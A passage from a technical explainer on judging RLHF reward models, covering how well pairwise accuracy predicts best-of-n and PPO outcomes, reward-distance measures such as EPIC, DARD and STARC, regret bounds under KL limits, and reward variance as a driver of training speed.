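In the experiments, when the reward model with no flipped labels was the reference, best-of-n against the other models, used as proxies, hardly ever lowered the reference reward. When the model with 15% of its labels flipped was the reference, the reference reward eventually fell for nearly every proxy, even though the accuracies were similar. Whether the reference reward falls therefore depends on the kind of error as well as the amount, and accuracy measures only the amount.

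### More answers per prompt, and other measures

The same experiments tested several ways of improving the prediction. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation between accuracy and the drop ratio from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. These gains are small, but the best-of-n correlation also became steadier. Drawing a new set of test answers typically changed it by 0.015 with five answers per prompt, compared with 0.04 with two.

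Rank correlations and the gain from picking the top answer predicted the outcome about as well as accuracy did, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.69. Calibration error barely predicted it, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. This is consistent with reward scale having little influence in the experiment, since best-of-n ignores scale and the PPO runs had no KL penalty to weigh against the reward.

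Whether to collect more answers per prompt depends on whether the budget pays for answers or comparisons. For a fixed number of answers, several per prompt generally predicted better than more prompts with two each, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. But ranking five answers takes people several comparisons. When Wen and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons and simulated labellers who sometimes chose the worse answer, extra answers still helped for best-of-n, though the benefits quickly ran out on a small budget, and made no significant difference for PPO. A team like the one in the example, which pays for each comparison and plans to use PPO, can keep to two answers per prompt.

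The test prompts should resemble those the policy will face, at least for best-of-n. Accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other categories. For PPO, the correlation between mathematics accuracy and mathematics results was only 0.15, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt changes the policy's answers to others.

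These reward models differed only in random label flips, so the experiment was well controlled but unlike a choice between real reward models. In a smaller test with best-of-n, the researchers varied the amount of training data instead, and the correlation was much lower. The main result is also not very stable. In a further set of PPO runs that varied the KL penalty, the correlation was 0.48 with no penalty, compared with 0.61 in the main results for what appears to be the same setting. It rose to 0.67 with a moderate penalty.

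### Real reward models

Malik and colleagues tested reward models with different training data and base models. In the best-of-n test, each of 113 reward models chose from 16 answers to each prompt, with prompts taken from seven evaluations. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their best-of-n results. This is strong evidence that the benchmark predicts best-of-n performance, although the researchers deliberately used a fairly weak language model to write the answers, because stronger ones gave so many correct answers that it mattered little which one was chosen.

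The PPO experiments used 17 reward models to train a policy that had averaged 54.1 on nine evaluations beforehand. The results fall into three groups.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on the policy or a close relative, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, but with preferences deliberately flipped in training | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
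| Built on a different model, or trained on different prompts | 5 | 65.8 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

Among the nine good, well-matched reward models, the benchmark score made no visible difference to how well the resulting policy scored. The reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark produced a policy that scored 60.2, and the one that scored 68.5 produced a policy that scored 59.8. A policy trained directly on one of the preference datasets, without a reward model, reached 60.3, so the data may have limited the policies' scores. The result reported for each reward model also came from the best checkpoint across several training settings, which would hide differences in how easily training goes wrong.

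The highest-scoring reward model, at 72.6, was built on a different descendant of Llama 3.1 than the policy was. It gave the best results in best-of-n, but PPO with it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks, and advise engineers to apply a successful reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the reward model. They don't establish why the mismatch hurts PPO so much. One possible cause is how widely the reward model's scores vary across the policy's answers, which accuracy doesn't measure.

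Lai and colleagues' study of reward models that explain their choices suggests that a model's reasons are a better predictor than its choices of how a policy trained with it will turn out. Their fidelity score is the share of test pairs for which the model chooses correctly and its reasons match a reference explanation. RRM-32B, the reward model mentioned earlier whose policy deteriorated despite normal accuracy, scored only 30.6% on HelpSteer3.

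Across the reward models tested in training, ordinary accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a Pearson correlation of 0.37 with the average performance of the resulting policies, compared with 0.95 for the fidelity score. On two other benchmarks, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.22 for accuracy, and 0.92 and 0.96 for fidelity.

Much of this gap comes from one reward model, RRM-32B. The correlations appear to cover only seven reward models, and recalculating them from the published figures without RRM-32B gives 0.81 for accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.90 for fidelity. Fidelity still has the higher correlation, and it flagged the one reward model that failed badly, which is perhaps the most useful thing a test can do. But training a 14-billion-parameter reward model on labels alone lowered its fidelity score from 44.5% to 40.1%, even though the resulting policy was slightly better, at 59.4 instead of 59.1.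 Fidelity also can't be measured for ordinary reward models, which output a number and no reasons.

### How few reward models the correlations rest on

The ± 2.8 points on the team's accuracy accounts for chance in which pairs ended up in the test. A correlation between test scores and training results also depends on which reward models the researchers happened to train, and adding test pairs doesn't reduce that dependence.

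Ma and colleagues tested their benchmark by using six reward models for best-of-n sampling and PPO. The Spearman correlation between the reward models' accuracy on the benchmark and the performance of the resulting policies was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. They argue that the rankings are robust because each accuracy comes from roughly 1,000 pairs in each domain. But with six reward models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. They also report a measure that gives extra weight to the top of the ranking, and their benchmark scored 0.92 and 0.93 on it. Two older personalised benchmarks scored 0.66 to 0.70 even though their Spearman correlations were close to zero, so high values on this measure are easy to reach.

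| Study | Reward models | Measure | Correlation with best-of-n results | Correlation with results of policy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairings | Pairwise accuracy | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 for best-of-n, 9 for PPO | Mainly best-of-four accuracy | 0.87 | −0.26 |
| Lai and colleagues | Apparently 7 | Pairwise accuracy | Not reported | 0.37 |
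| Lai and colleagues | Apparently 7 | Fidelity score | Not reported | 0.95 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Pairwise accuracy | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The correlation of −0.26 comes from the published scores of the nine well-matched reward models. Adding the three trained on flipped preferences raises it to 0.88. Nearly any test can distinguish a sound reward model from one trained on flipped preferences, so a study that includes a few terrible reward models will find a high correlation even if the test is useless for choosing among good ones, which is the choice most teams face.

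With 113 reward models, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.87 is about 0.82 to 0.91. With seven, the interval is −0.53 to 0.88 for a correlation of 0.37, and 0.68 to 0.99 for a correlation of 0.95. The seven-model intervals are too narrow because they assume the reward models are unrelated, and six of the seven came from two base models. The evidence that accuracy predicts best-of-n results is therefore good. For policy gradient training, the evidence supports using accuracy to reject bad reward models, but not to choose between models whose accuracies are within a few points of each other.

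### Whether the test answers must come from the policy

The reason to test a reward model on the policy's own answers is that it will have to score those answers, and it may fail on them even if it does well on answers from other sources.

Wen and colleagues tested whether test answers need to come from the policy by building test sets with answers from one language model at a time. When the answers came from the policy's starting model, accuracy had a correlation of 0.65 with PPO results, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for three other models and 0.61 for RewardBench's original mixture. For best-of-n, the policy's own answers gave the lowest correlation, 0.64, while the original mixture gave 0.75. The advantage for PPO is slight, since the correlation typically varies by about 0.04 from one set of test answers to another. The researchers conclude that sampling from the policy may be unnecessary.

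They found that the quality of the answers mattered more than their source. The most predictive comparisons were between middling and poor answers for best-of-n, and between very good and middling answers for PPO. PPO moves the policy further, so by the end of training the policy mostly produces answers that would have ranked near the top at the start, and the reward model has to rank those correctly.

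This result weakens the case against on-policy testing. The answers in the experiment came from the policy before training, so the test didn't cover the kind of answers the policy would give as training changed it. The failures that Malik and colleagues saw don't settle the matter either, because they use "on-policy" to describe a reward model built on the same family of models as the policy, and their test answers came from many sources. Nobody could have predicted the failures from those scores, but it's unclear whether a test on the policy's own answers would have done better.

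The team's 1,000 held-out pairs already come from its current model. To test the reward model on answers closer to those that optimisation would produce, the team could sample 16 answers to each of 200 new prompts, take the one the reward model scores highest, and ask people to compare it with one of the others chosen at random. If people prefer the top-scoring answer only about half the time, the reward model isn't selecting better answers, however accurate it is on the held-out pairs.

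### Labelling only the pairs on which reward models disagree

A team often wants to know which of two reward models is better rather than how accurate each one is. Most labels in a random test set don't help with this, because the two models rank most pairs the same way, and the label on such a pair affects both accuracies equally.

Suppose the team trains a second reward model with different settings and runs both on 10,000 unlabelled pairs. They disagree on 1,200. The team pays for labels on 200 of these, chosen at random, and finds that the new model is right on 120. Its share of 60% has a standard error of 3.5 points, so it is very probably the better model. Over all 10,000 pairs, its accuracy is higher by

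12% × (60% − 40%) = 2.4 percentage points

with a standard error of 0.8. Getting the same precision from random pairs would take about 1,700 labels. Picking informative pairs for training had mixed results in the studies described earlier, but here the saving follows from arithmetic, because the two models no longer change while people label the pairs.

With more than two reward models, the team can choose the pairs on which the models split most evenly. The resulting scores are meaningful only for comparing those models. A 60% score on these pairs doesn't mean 60% accuracy in general, and the test would be easier or harder for a reward model that wasn't used to choose the pairs than for those that were.

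The pairs on which reward models disagree also tend to be close in quality, and labellers make more mistakes on close pairs, so it is worth collecting three labels for each. More labels won't reveal faults that the reward models share, because the models will mostly agree on the pairs those faults affect. Ensembles have the same limitation.

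## Comparing the learned reward with a reference reward

Ranking accuracy depends only on which answer scored higher, not by how much. A reference reward gives every answer a number, so researchers can also compare the scores themselves. The obvious method, averaging the absolute differences between the two rewards' scores, can be badly misleading. If the reference reward gives two answers 1 and 0 and the reward model gives them 101 and 100, the average difference is 100, even though both score the first answer 1 point higher. If the reference scores are instead 0.01 and 0 and the model's are 0 and 0.01, the average difference is only 0.01, but training on the two rewards would produce opposite policies.

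### Changes that leave the ranking of policies alone

A reward ranks policies by the average score each one earns. A useful distance between rewards should ignore any constant added to all the scores for a prompt, since, as explained earlier, it makes no difference to the trained policy. The distance should also ignore scale, because multiplying every score by the same positive number changes the gaps between the policies' averages but not their order.

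For a single prompt, the comparison should ignore only multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant, because any other change to a reward alters how it ranks some probability distributions over the answers. A reward model can therefore rank every answer correctly and still rank policies incorrectly. Suppose three answers have reference scores of 0, 1 and 3, and a reward model gives them 0, 1 and 1.5. Its ranking accuracy is 100%. A policy that always gives the middle answer scores 1 under both rewards, but one that splits its answers equally between the worst and the best averages 1.5 under the reference reward and 0.75 under the reward model, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

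Tasks with several steps, such as steering a robot, allow another harmless change called potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state the agent can be in, and pays the agent for moving to a state with a higher potential:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. If γ is 1 and the potential is minus the distance in metres to a goal, a robot that moves from 3 metres away to 2 earns an extra 1, and loses it if it steps back. Every route from that starting point to the goal earns the same extra 3 in total, so the shaping can't change which route is best. But it can make the rewards for individual steps look very different.

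### EPIC

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores all of these changes. EPIC is computed in three steps.

The first removes the shaping. For a step from state s to state s′ by action a, EPIC replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

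where the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random from chosen distributions. If someone raises the potential of s by 5, R(s, a, s′) falls by 5, but so does the average of R(s, A, S′), and subtracting the second from the first cancels the change. The term with R(s′, A, S′) does the same for the next state, and the last term removes any constant.

The second step calculates the Pearson correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution. Correlation ignores scale. The third step turns the correlation into a distance:

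distance = √((1 − correlation) / 2)

A correlation of 0.92 gives √0.04, or 0.2. Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated rewards 0.71 and opposite rewards 1.

Distances calculated this way obey the triangle inequality, which matters when the reference reward is a stand-in for the true reward. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a reward model is 0.2 from the stand-in, the reward model is at most 0.25 from the true reward. The calculation is also fast. In a simple task where a point moves along a line, a rough estimate took 17 seconds, while one alternative method took 31 hours.

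Gleave and colleagues tested whether EPIC predicts the result of training. They learned rewards for a maze in several ways, trained an agent on each, and scored the agents with the true reward. They also designed a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one spot far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal. The table shows EPIC distances from the true reward for steps sampled from random movement, from an expert, or from a mixture of the two. An agent trained on the true reward scored −5.19 (higher is better).

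| Learned reward | Random steps | Expert steps | Mixture | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| From demonstrations, using states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| From demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

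For the four learned rewards, EPIC distinguishes the good ones from the bad with any of the three samples. It also predicted which rewards would work in a second maze with the wall in a different place. EPIC fails on Mirage unless the sample includes the misleading spot, which random movement and the expert both rarely reach. With random steps, Mirage has the smallest distance in the table, even though the agent trained on it is almost the worst.

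The proof that EPIC limits regret has a condition that covers this failure. Regret here is the true reward lost by using the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. Gleave and colleagues show that

regret ≤ 16 × K × size of the true reward × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

where the size is a root-mean-square average, and K is the largest number of times more often that either reward's optimal policy makes any step than the step appears in the sample. If the policy trained on Mirage visits the misleading spot 1,000 times as often as the sample does, K is at least 1,000. The guarantee still holds, but it allows so much regret that it's useless.

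### The form for single answers

A chatbot answering one prompt takes a single action and then stops, so there is no next state and γ can be set to 0. The first step of EPIC then reduces to subtracting the prompt's average score from each answer's score. The average must include only answers to that prompt, since a recipe isn't a possible reply to a legal question.

Suppose there are two prompts with three answers each:

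| | Reference scores | Reward model scores | Reference, centred | Reward model, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 10, 12, 14 | −1, 0, 1 | −2, 0, 2 |
| Prompt 2 | 0, 1, 2 | −5, −1, −3 | −1, 0, 1 | −2, 2, 0 |

The raw scores differ by 7.5 on average and have a correlation of 0.16, which makes the reward model look very poor. Centring the scores raises the correlation to 0.75, which gives a distance of 0.35. The remaining distance comes from the reward model swapping the top two answers to the second prompt, its only mistake.

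Skipping the centring can also make a reward model look better than it is. If both rewards give every answer to an easy prompt a high score and every answer to a hard one a low score, the raw correlation may be close to 1 even though the two rewards rank different answers to each prompt as best. Gleave and colleagues prove an equivalent result for tasks with varying starting states. For any two rewards, a suitable choice of shaping can bring the correlation between total rewards arbitrarily close to 1.

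### DARD and STARC

In a task with several steps, EPIC averages rewards over randomly paired states, including pairs that no agent could move between. The learned reward was not trained on impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting across a room, so its scores for them are arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduced DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which uses a model of the environment to draw next states that the agent could reach, or nearly so. DARD keeps EPIC's correlation step.

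This made a large difference in a task where an agent has to avoid bouncing balls. One learned reward trained an agent as well as the true reward did, but its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.690, while its DARD distance was 0.028. In a task with a robot arm, EPIC wrongly put the reward learned from comparisons slightly closer to the true one than the reward learned from labels (0.165 against 0.182). The agent trained on the comparison reward scored only 32.8, against 82.3 for the agent trained on the label reward. DARD ordered the two rewards correctly, at 0.064 for comparisons and 0.050 for labels, but the gap was small given how differently the agents performed. Wulfe and colleagues advise against DARD where all the steps available from a state earn nearly the same reward, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison.

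*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a more general family of distances, called standardised reward comparison (STARC), that also removes harmless differences in how reward is spread across an action's possible outcomes. For example, if an action leads to heads or tails with equal probability, a reward of 4 for heads and 0 for tails has the same average as a reward of 2 for both. Switching between these rewards doesn't change any policy's expected reward, but EPIC and DARD can treat them as different. STARC relies on an earlier proof that this redistribution, potential shaping and positive scaling are the only changes that preserve the ranking of all policies in a given environment. A STARC distance removes the first two, divides each reward by its overall size to remove the third, and measures how far apart the results are.

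Skalse and colleagues also measure regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. If every policy earns between 100 and 101, a loss of 1 is as bad as possible, although it looks small next to rewards of 100. EPIC's guarantee limits regret relative to the size of the rewards. They prove that EPIC can't guarantee a limit relative to the gap, whereas every STARC distance can. A large STARC distance also guarantees that some change of policy would look like an improvement under one reward while causing a large loss under the other.

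| Distance | Does a small distance limit regret? | Does a large distance mean high worst-case regret? |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Yes, relative to the size of the reward numbers, with the factor K | No |
| DARD | No proof | Not in every environment |
| STARC | Yes, as a share of the gap between best and worst policies | Yes |

The proofs for STARC assume a finite number of states and actions, and their constants depend on the environment. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can have the second guarantee across all environments, because in some environments nothing the agent does affects its reward. This objection doesn't apply to STARC, which is defined for one environment at a time.

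Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance that measures size in the same way as the other two. A different measure of size raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while a poor choice of measure lowered EPIC's to 0.052. In a larger task where the distance had to be estimated from samples, a reward equivalent to the true one had an estimated distance of 0.90 instead of 0, because noise in the estimate always adds to the distance. The reversed reward had an estimated distance of 1.71, and the estimates ranked all the rewards correctly, so estimated distances are safer for ranking rewards than for judging one on its own.

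For single answers, the three methods' adjustments all reduce to subtracting the prompt's average reward. For a team comparing chatbot rewards, deciding which answers to include and how much weight to give each therefore matters more than choosing between the methods.

### A small average error with a large regret

Suppose 50% of a policy's answers to a prompt are good, with a reference score of 1, and 49.9% are poor, with a score of 0. The remaining 0.1% have a score of −1, perhaps because they invent a convincing source. The proxy reward matches the reference except on these last answers, which it scores 2. Its mean absolute error is 3 × 0.001, or 0.003, and it orders 99.8% of random pairs of answers correctly.

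If nothing restricts optimisation, the policy eventually always gives the invented source, because that answer has the highest proxy reward. The policy's average proxy reward rises from 0.50 to 2, while its average reference reward falls from 0.50 to −1. The highest reference reward it could have reached is 1, so the regret is as large as it can be.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), by Fluri and colleagues, explains why low error on the training distribution doesn't guarantee low regret. The average error weights each answer by how often the starting policy gives it, but optimisation changes how often the policy gives each answer.

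If the proxy is never off by more than some amount on any answer, the loss from optimising it (the regret) is at most twice that amount, because the proxy can overrate the chosen answer and underrate the best one. A limit on the average error gives such a guarantee only when no answer is too rare. If the rarest answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, an average error of 0.003 allows an error of 3 on that answer, and so a regret of up to 6. This guarantees nothing when the most that can be lost is 2. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.00005. Language models can give so many different answers, most of them far rarer than 1 in 1,000, that no realistic test could show that the average error is small enough.

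Centring and correlating the scores doesn't solve this. If the answers come from the starting policy, the distance between the proxy and the reference is 0.09, which looks reassuring. For the same two reward functions, the distance is 0.87 if the three kinds of answer have equal weight, and 0.90 if half the answers come from the starting policy and half from the optimised one.

A penalty on KL divergence discourages moving probability onto rare answers. The table shows the best policy under such a penalty for the same example, calculated with the earlier formula. A smaller β means a weaker penalty.

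| β | Share of answers with the invented source | Average proxy reward | Average reference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 0.4 | 2.2% | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 22.8% | 1.22 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 97.8% | 1.98 | −0.96 |

With a strong penalty, the faulty proxy is still worth using, because the policy gives far more good answers and hardly any invented sources. But no fixed value of β is safe for every proxy with a low average error. If the proxy scored the invented source 10 instead of 2, the average error would still be only 0.011, but the best policy with β at 1 would give that answer 92% of the time.

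A limit on the KL divergence is more reliable than a penalty because it doesn't depend on how high the faulty score is. A policy that keeps its KL divergence from the starting policy below 0.1 can give the invented source at most about 4% of the time. Giving that source every time would require a KL divergence of 6.9. However, only a tight limit protects against rare errors, and a tight limit also restricts how much the policy can improve.

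Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simplified policy, errors on sufficiently rare answers barely affect policy gradient training over a fixed time. The longer training lasts, the rarer those answers have to be. The policy in the example might therefore improve for a long time before it found the invented source.

### Pairwise win-rate error

Best-of-n has a built-in limit of this kind. Best-of-16 returns the invented source only when it is among the 16 answers, which happens 1.6% of the time, whereas best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time. Best-of-n also ignores the scale of the scores, unlike the squared error, which is the average squared difference between proxy and reference scores.

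*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues for replacing squared error with pairwise win-rate error when best-of-n is used. The calculation draws two answers from the starting policy and checks whether the proxy and the reference reward agree on the winner. Opposite winners count as 1, a tie under only one of the rewards counts as a half, and agreement counts as 0. The error is the average over many pairs. Without ties, it is 1 minus the usual pairwise accuracy, measured on pairs of the policy's own answers. In the example, the error is 0.002.

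They also argue that the result should be measured as a win rate, since people usually compare answers rather than supply the numerical rewards that squared error requires. Earlier theoretical work assumed a small squared error, measured regret in expected reward, and found best-of-n inferior to a more complicated method. Under the new assumptions, best-of-n is close to optimal.

Their upper limit on the win rate lost, compared with any chosen better policy, has two parts. The first is proportional to

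n × e × log(1/e)

where e is the pairwise win-rate error. It grows with n because more samples give the proxy more chances to find an answer that it overrates. The second part shrinks as n grows, because with too few samples even a perfect reward model may have no excellent answer to choose. The best n balances the two. Sriraman and Block prove that no method that picks an answer using only samples and proxy scores can do better in the worst case, apart from a logarithmic factor.

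A proposed variant picks at random from a fixed top fraction of the answers instead of returning the top one, so it doesn't get worse as n increases. In the example, with 1,000 samples and a top tenth, it would return the invented source about 1% of the time instead of 63%. The engineer still has to choose the fraction well.

We can infer little about expected reward from a small pairwise win-rate error. If the invented source had a reference score of −1,000, perhaps because it led someone to take a dangerous dose of medicine, the pairwise error would still be 0.002. Best-of-16 would still win about 74% of comparisons with the starting policy, as before, but its average reference reward would be about −15. Win rate is a reasonable objective when the worst answer is only disappointing, but not when rare answers can do serious harm.

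The limit is also loose at the accuracies of real reward models. The team's reward model has a corrected accuracy of 80%, so its pairwise error is about 0.2 if its test pairs are typical of the model's answers. Even without the unknown constant, the first part of the limit then exceeds 1 from n = 4 onwards, which is uninformative because no method can lose more than 100% of its comparisons. Best-of-n often works with reward models like this one, so the theory is more useful for choosing which error to measure than for predicting how large n should be.

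### Simulations, audits and language models

All of these distances need a reference reward and a chosen distribution of answers. A survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), recommends EPIC, DARD and STARC for offline evaluation when the true rewards are known, because they don't require training a policy. These distances suit simulations, where the researcher wrote the true reward, better than live annotation, where the team has comparisons but no scores.

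The experiments that introduced the three distances used mazes, simulated robots and small artificial environments, so they don't show how well a distance predicts the result of training a language model. The experiments by Wen and colleagues come closest, since they tested measures of reward error against the results of optimising a language model. They also adapted the definition of regret to include a limit on KL divergence:

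regret = (best reward − achieved reward) / (best reward − worst reward)

where the best and worst are over all policies within the limit. If those are 1 and 0 and the trained policy reaches 0.7, the regret is 0.3. The normalised drop ratio described earlier is their practical substitute for this.

An audit can still use the single-answer distance. When a team replaces its reward model, it can score 16 answers to each of 200 prompts with both versions, centre the scores for each prompt and calculate the distance, without paying for any labels. A distance of 0.05 would mean that the new version gives much the same scores on those answers, and a distance of 0.4 would be a reason to read the answers on which the two differ most. Gleave and colleagues also suggest grouping reward models from different methods by distance, on the theory that a large group is more likely to be right, but such agreement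 is weak evidence if the models all learned from the same labellers.

The choice of answers deserves more care than the formula. In the maze, only the mixture of random and expert steps exposed Mirage. The equivalent for a chatbot is a mixture of ordinary answers and answers from a policy optimised against the reward model. Collecting the second kind requires some of the optimisation that the distance was meant to avoid. Best-of-n is a simple way to start, because the top-scoring answers out of a few hundred include some of the rare ones that the reward model overrates.

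## Measuring how far the reward separates the policy's own answers

Best-of-n depends only on how the reward model ranks answers, but policy gradient training also depends on how far apart the scores are. A reward model that ranks well can therefore train a policy badly, as happened when Malik and colleagues used their highest-scoring reward model for PPO. Reward variance, the spread of a reward model's scores over answers sampled from the policy for one prompt, may explain some of these failures.

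### Calculating reward variance

The calculation needs no labels. For each prompt, engineers sample several answers from the policy, score them with the reward model, and take the average squared distance from the prompt's mean score. Scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3, for example, have a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.5. Averaging the variances over many prompts gives one figure for each pair of reward model and policy.

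Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, sampled 10 answers to each of 500 prompts. If scores follow a normal distribution, a variance estimated from 10 answers is typically off by 47%, which is too imprecise to judge a single prompt. Averaging over 500 prompts reduces this error to about 2%, though the choice of prompts adds some error.

Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so reward variances are comparable only when the reward models share a scale. Razin and colleagues pooled each reward model's 5,000 scores, subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation. The pooled scores then have a variance of 1, so the reward variance is the share of the total variance that lies within prompts rather than between them.

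A drawback of this scale is that the reward variance can be low just because the reward model scores answers to some prompts higher overall than answers to others. Suppose a reward model gives the two answers to each of two prompts scores of 1 and 3. All the spread is within prompts, so the reward variance is 1. If the second prompt's scores were 11 and 13 instead, the reward variance would fall to 1/26, or about 0.04, even though adding a constant to a prompt's scores doesn't change which policy is best.

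### Why a small spread slows training

In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable weight, which policy gradient training changes at a rate of

probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

Suppose a prompt has four equally likely answers and two reward models score them as follows.

| | Worst answer | Second worst | Second best | Best answer | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
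| Cautious model's scores | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.000125 |
| Resulting change in weight | −0.004 | −0.001 | 0.001 | 0.004 | |
| Bold model's scores | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.1475 |
| Resulting change in weight | −0.063 | −0.113 | 0.038 | 0.138 | |

The cautious model ranks all the answers correctly, while the bold one gets one of the six pairs wrong. But if the reference scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the average reference reward initially rises 30 times as fast with the bold model.

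Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a limit for language models, whose answers all share the same weights. The gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the scores of the model's answers, raised to the power 2/3. The limit applies however good or bad the answers are, so a policy whose answers are all equally poor gets almost no gradient to improve them. PPO has the same problem, and Adam, the usual method for adjusting step sizes, doesn't solve it. Adam rescales the update for a whole batch, so prompts whose scores vary little still contribute less than the others.

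In three of the seven text datasets, the model's own answers to many prompts earned almost the same reward even though they had room to improve, and training did little for those prompts. Raising the learning rate didn't help enough. Having the model imitate example answers first worked better. On some datasets, imitation on 1% of the prompts was enough for later training to reach 96% of the reward it reached after imitation on all of them.

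### The minimum training time

A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, since the gradient might grow quickly. Razin and colleagues prove in the 2025 paper that it can't when reward variance is low. For the average reward to rise by a given amount, training needs at least

time ≥ C × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

This holds for the reference reward as well as the proxy. C depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length, and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights.

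In the four-answer example, the bold model's variance is 1,180 times the cautious model's. The cube root of 1,180 is about 10.6, so the cautious model's minimum time is about 10.6 times as long, all else equal. For policies with a separate weight for each answer, the proof gives a power of −1/2 instead of −1/3, and the ratio is about 34.

The theorem can't predict how long a real training run will take. The denominator of C contains eight times the square of the maximum answer length, which is about 2 million for answers of 512 tokens, so the guaranteed minimum time is tiny. The proof also assumes exact gradients and very small steps. Because the theorem gives only a minimum time, high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress or progress in the right direction.

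In the example, the cautious model is at a disadvantage only because of the scale of its scores. Multiplying them by 34 would give it the same variance as the bold model, and the reference reward would then rise about 15% faster than with the bold model. Real reward models are harder to fix this way. Razin and colleagues warn that multiplying the scores also amplifies the noise from estimating the gradient with a few sampled answers, and doing so didn't change their findings in preliminary experiments.

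They also prove that, for any starting policy of the simple kind, some perfectly accurate reward model is arbitrarily slow, while another that gets nearly every pair wrong is fast. The fast one gives a top score to one good answer and low scores, in the wrong order, to all the others. With 1,000 possible answers, it would order at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. Both reward models are deliberately extreme, so they don't show how often accuracy is a poor guide to speed in practice.

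### Seven reward functions for one policy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on each of seven reward functions. One was ArmoRM, an existing reward model that also served as the reference reward. Five were proxies trained on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, with varying shares of prompts whose answers came from the policy itself. The last was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserves every ranking but removes nearly all the spread in scores on those prompts.

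| Reward function | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
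| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training the reward model on the policy's own answers doubled the reward variance, from 0.314 to 0.630. It also made the reward model more accurate on those answers but less accurate on answers from elsewhere.

They then trained the policy with RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each sampled answer with the other answers to the same prompt. The perfectly accurate but shrunken reward raised the reference reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did, partly because half of its prompts gave the policy almost nothing to learn from. More surprisingly, during the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the ArmoRM score faster than training on the unchanged ArmoRM did.

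After one epoch, the gain in reference reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. Its correlation with the average of reward variance and accuracy was 0.94, where accuracy is the mean of the two accuracies in the table. One epoch in this software covers only half the prompts, so these correlations are for the very beginning of training.

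The correlations also rest on very few points. The published rank correlations are possible with six reward functions but not with seven, so the calculation probably left out the unchanged ArmoRM. With six points, the 95% interval is about 0.07 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.83, and −0.93 to 0.52 for the correlation of −0.51. The negative correlation depends on including a perfectly accurate reward that the researchers had deliberately made slow. They say that accuracy won't always correlate negatively with the gain.

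### Weaker results with a smaller policy

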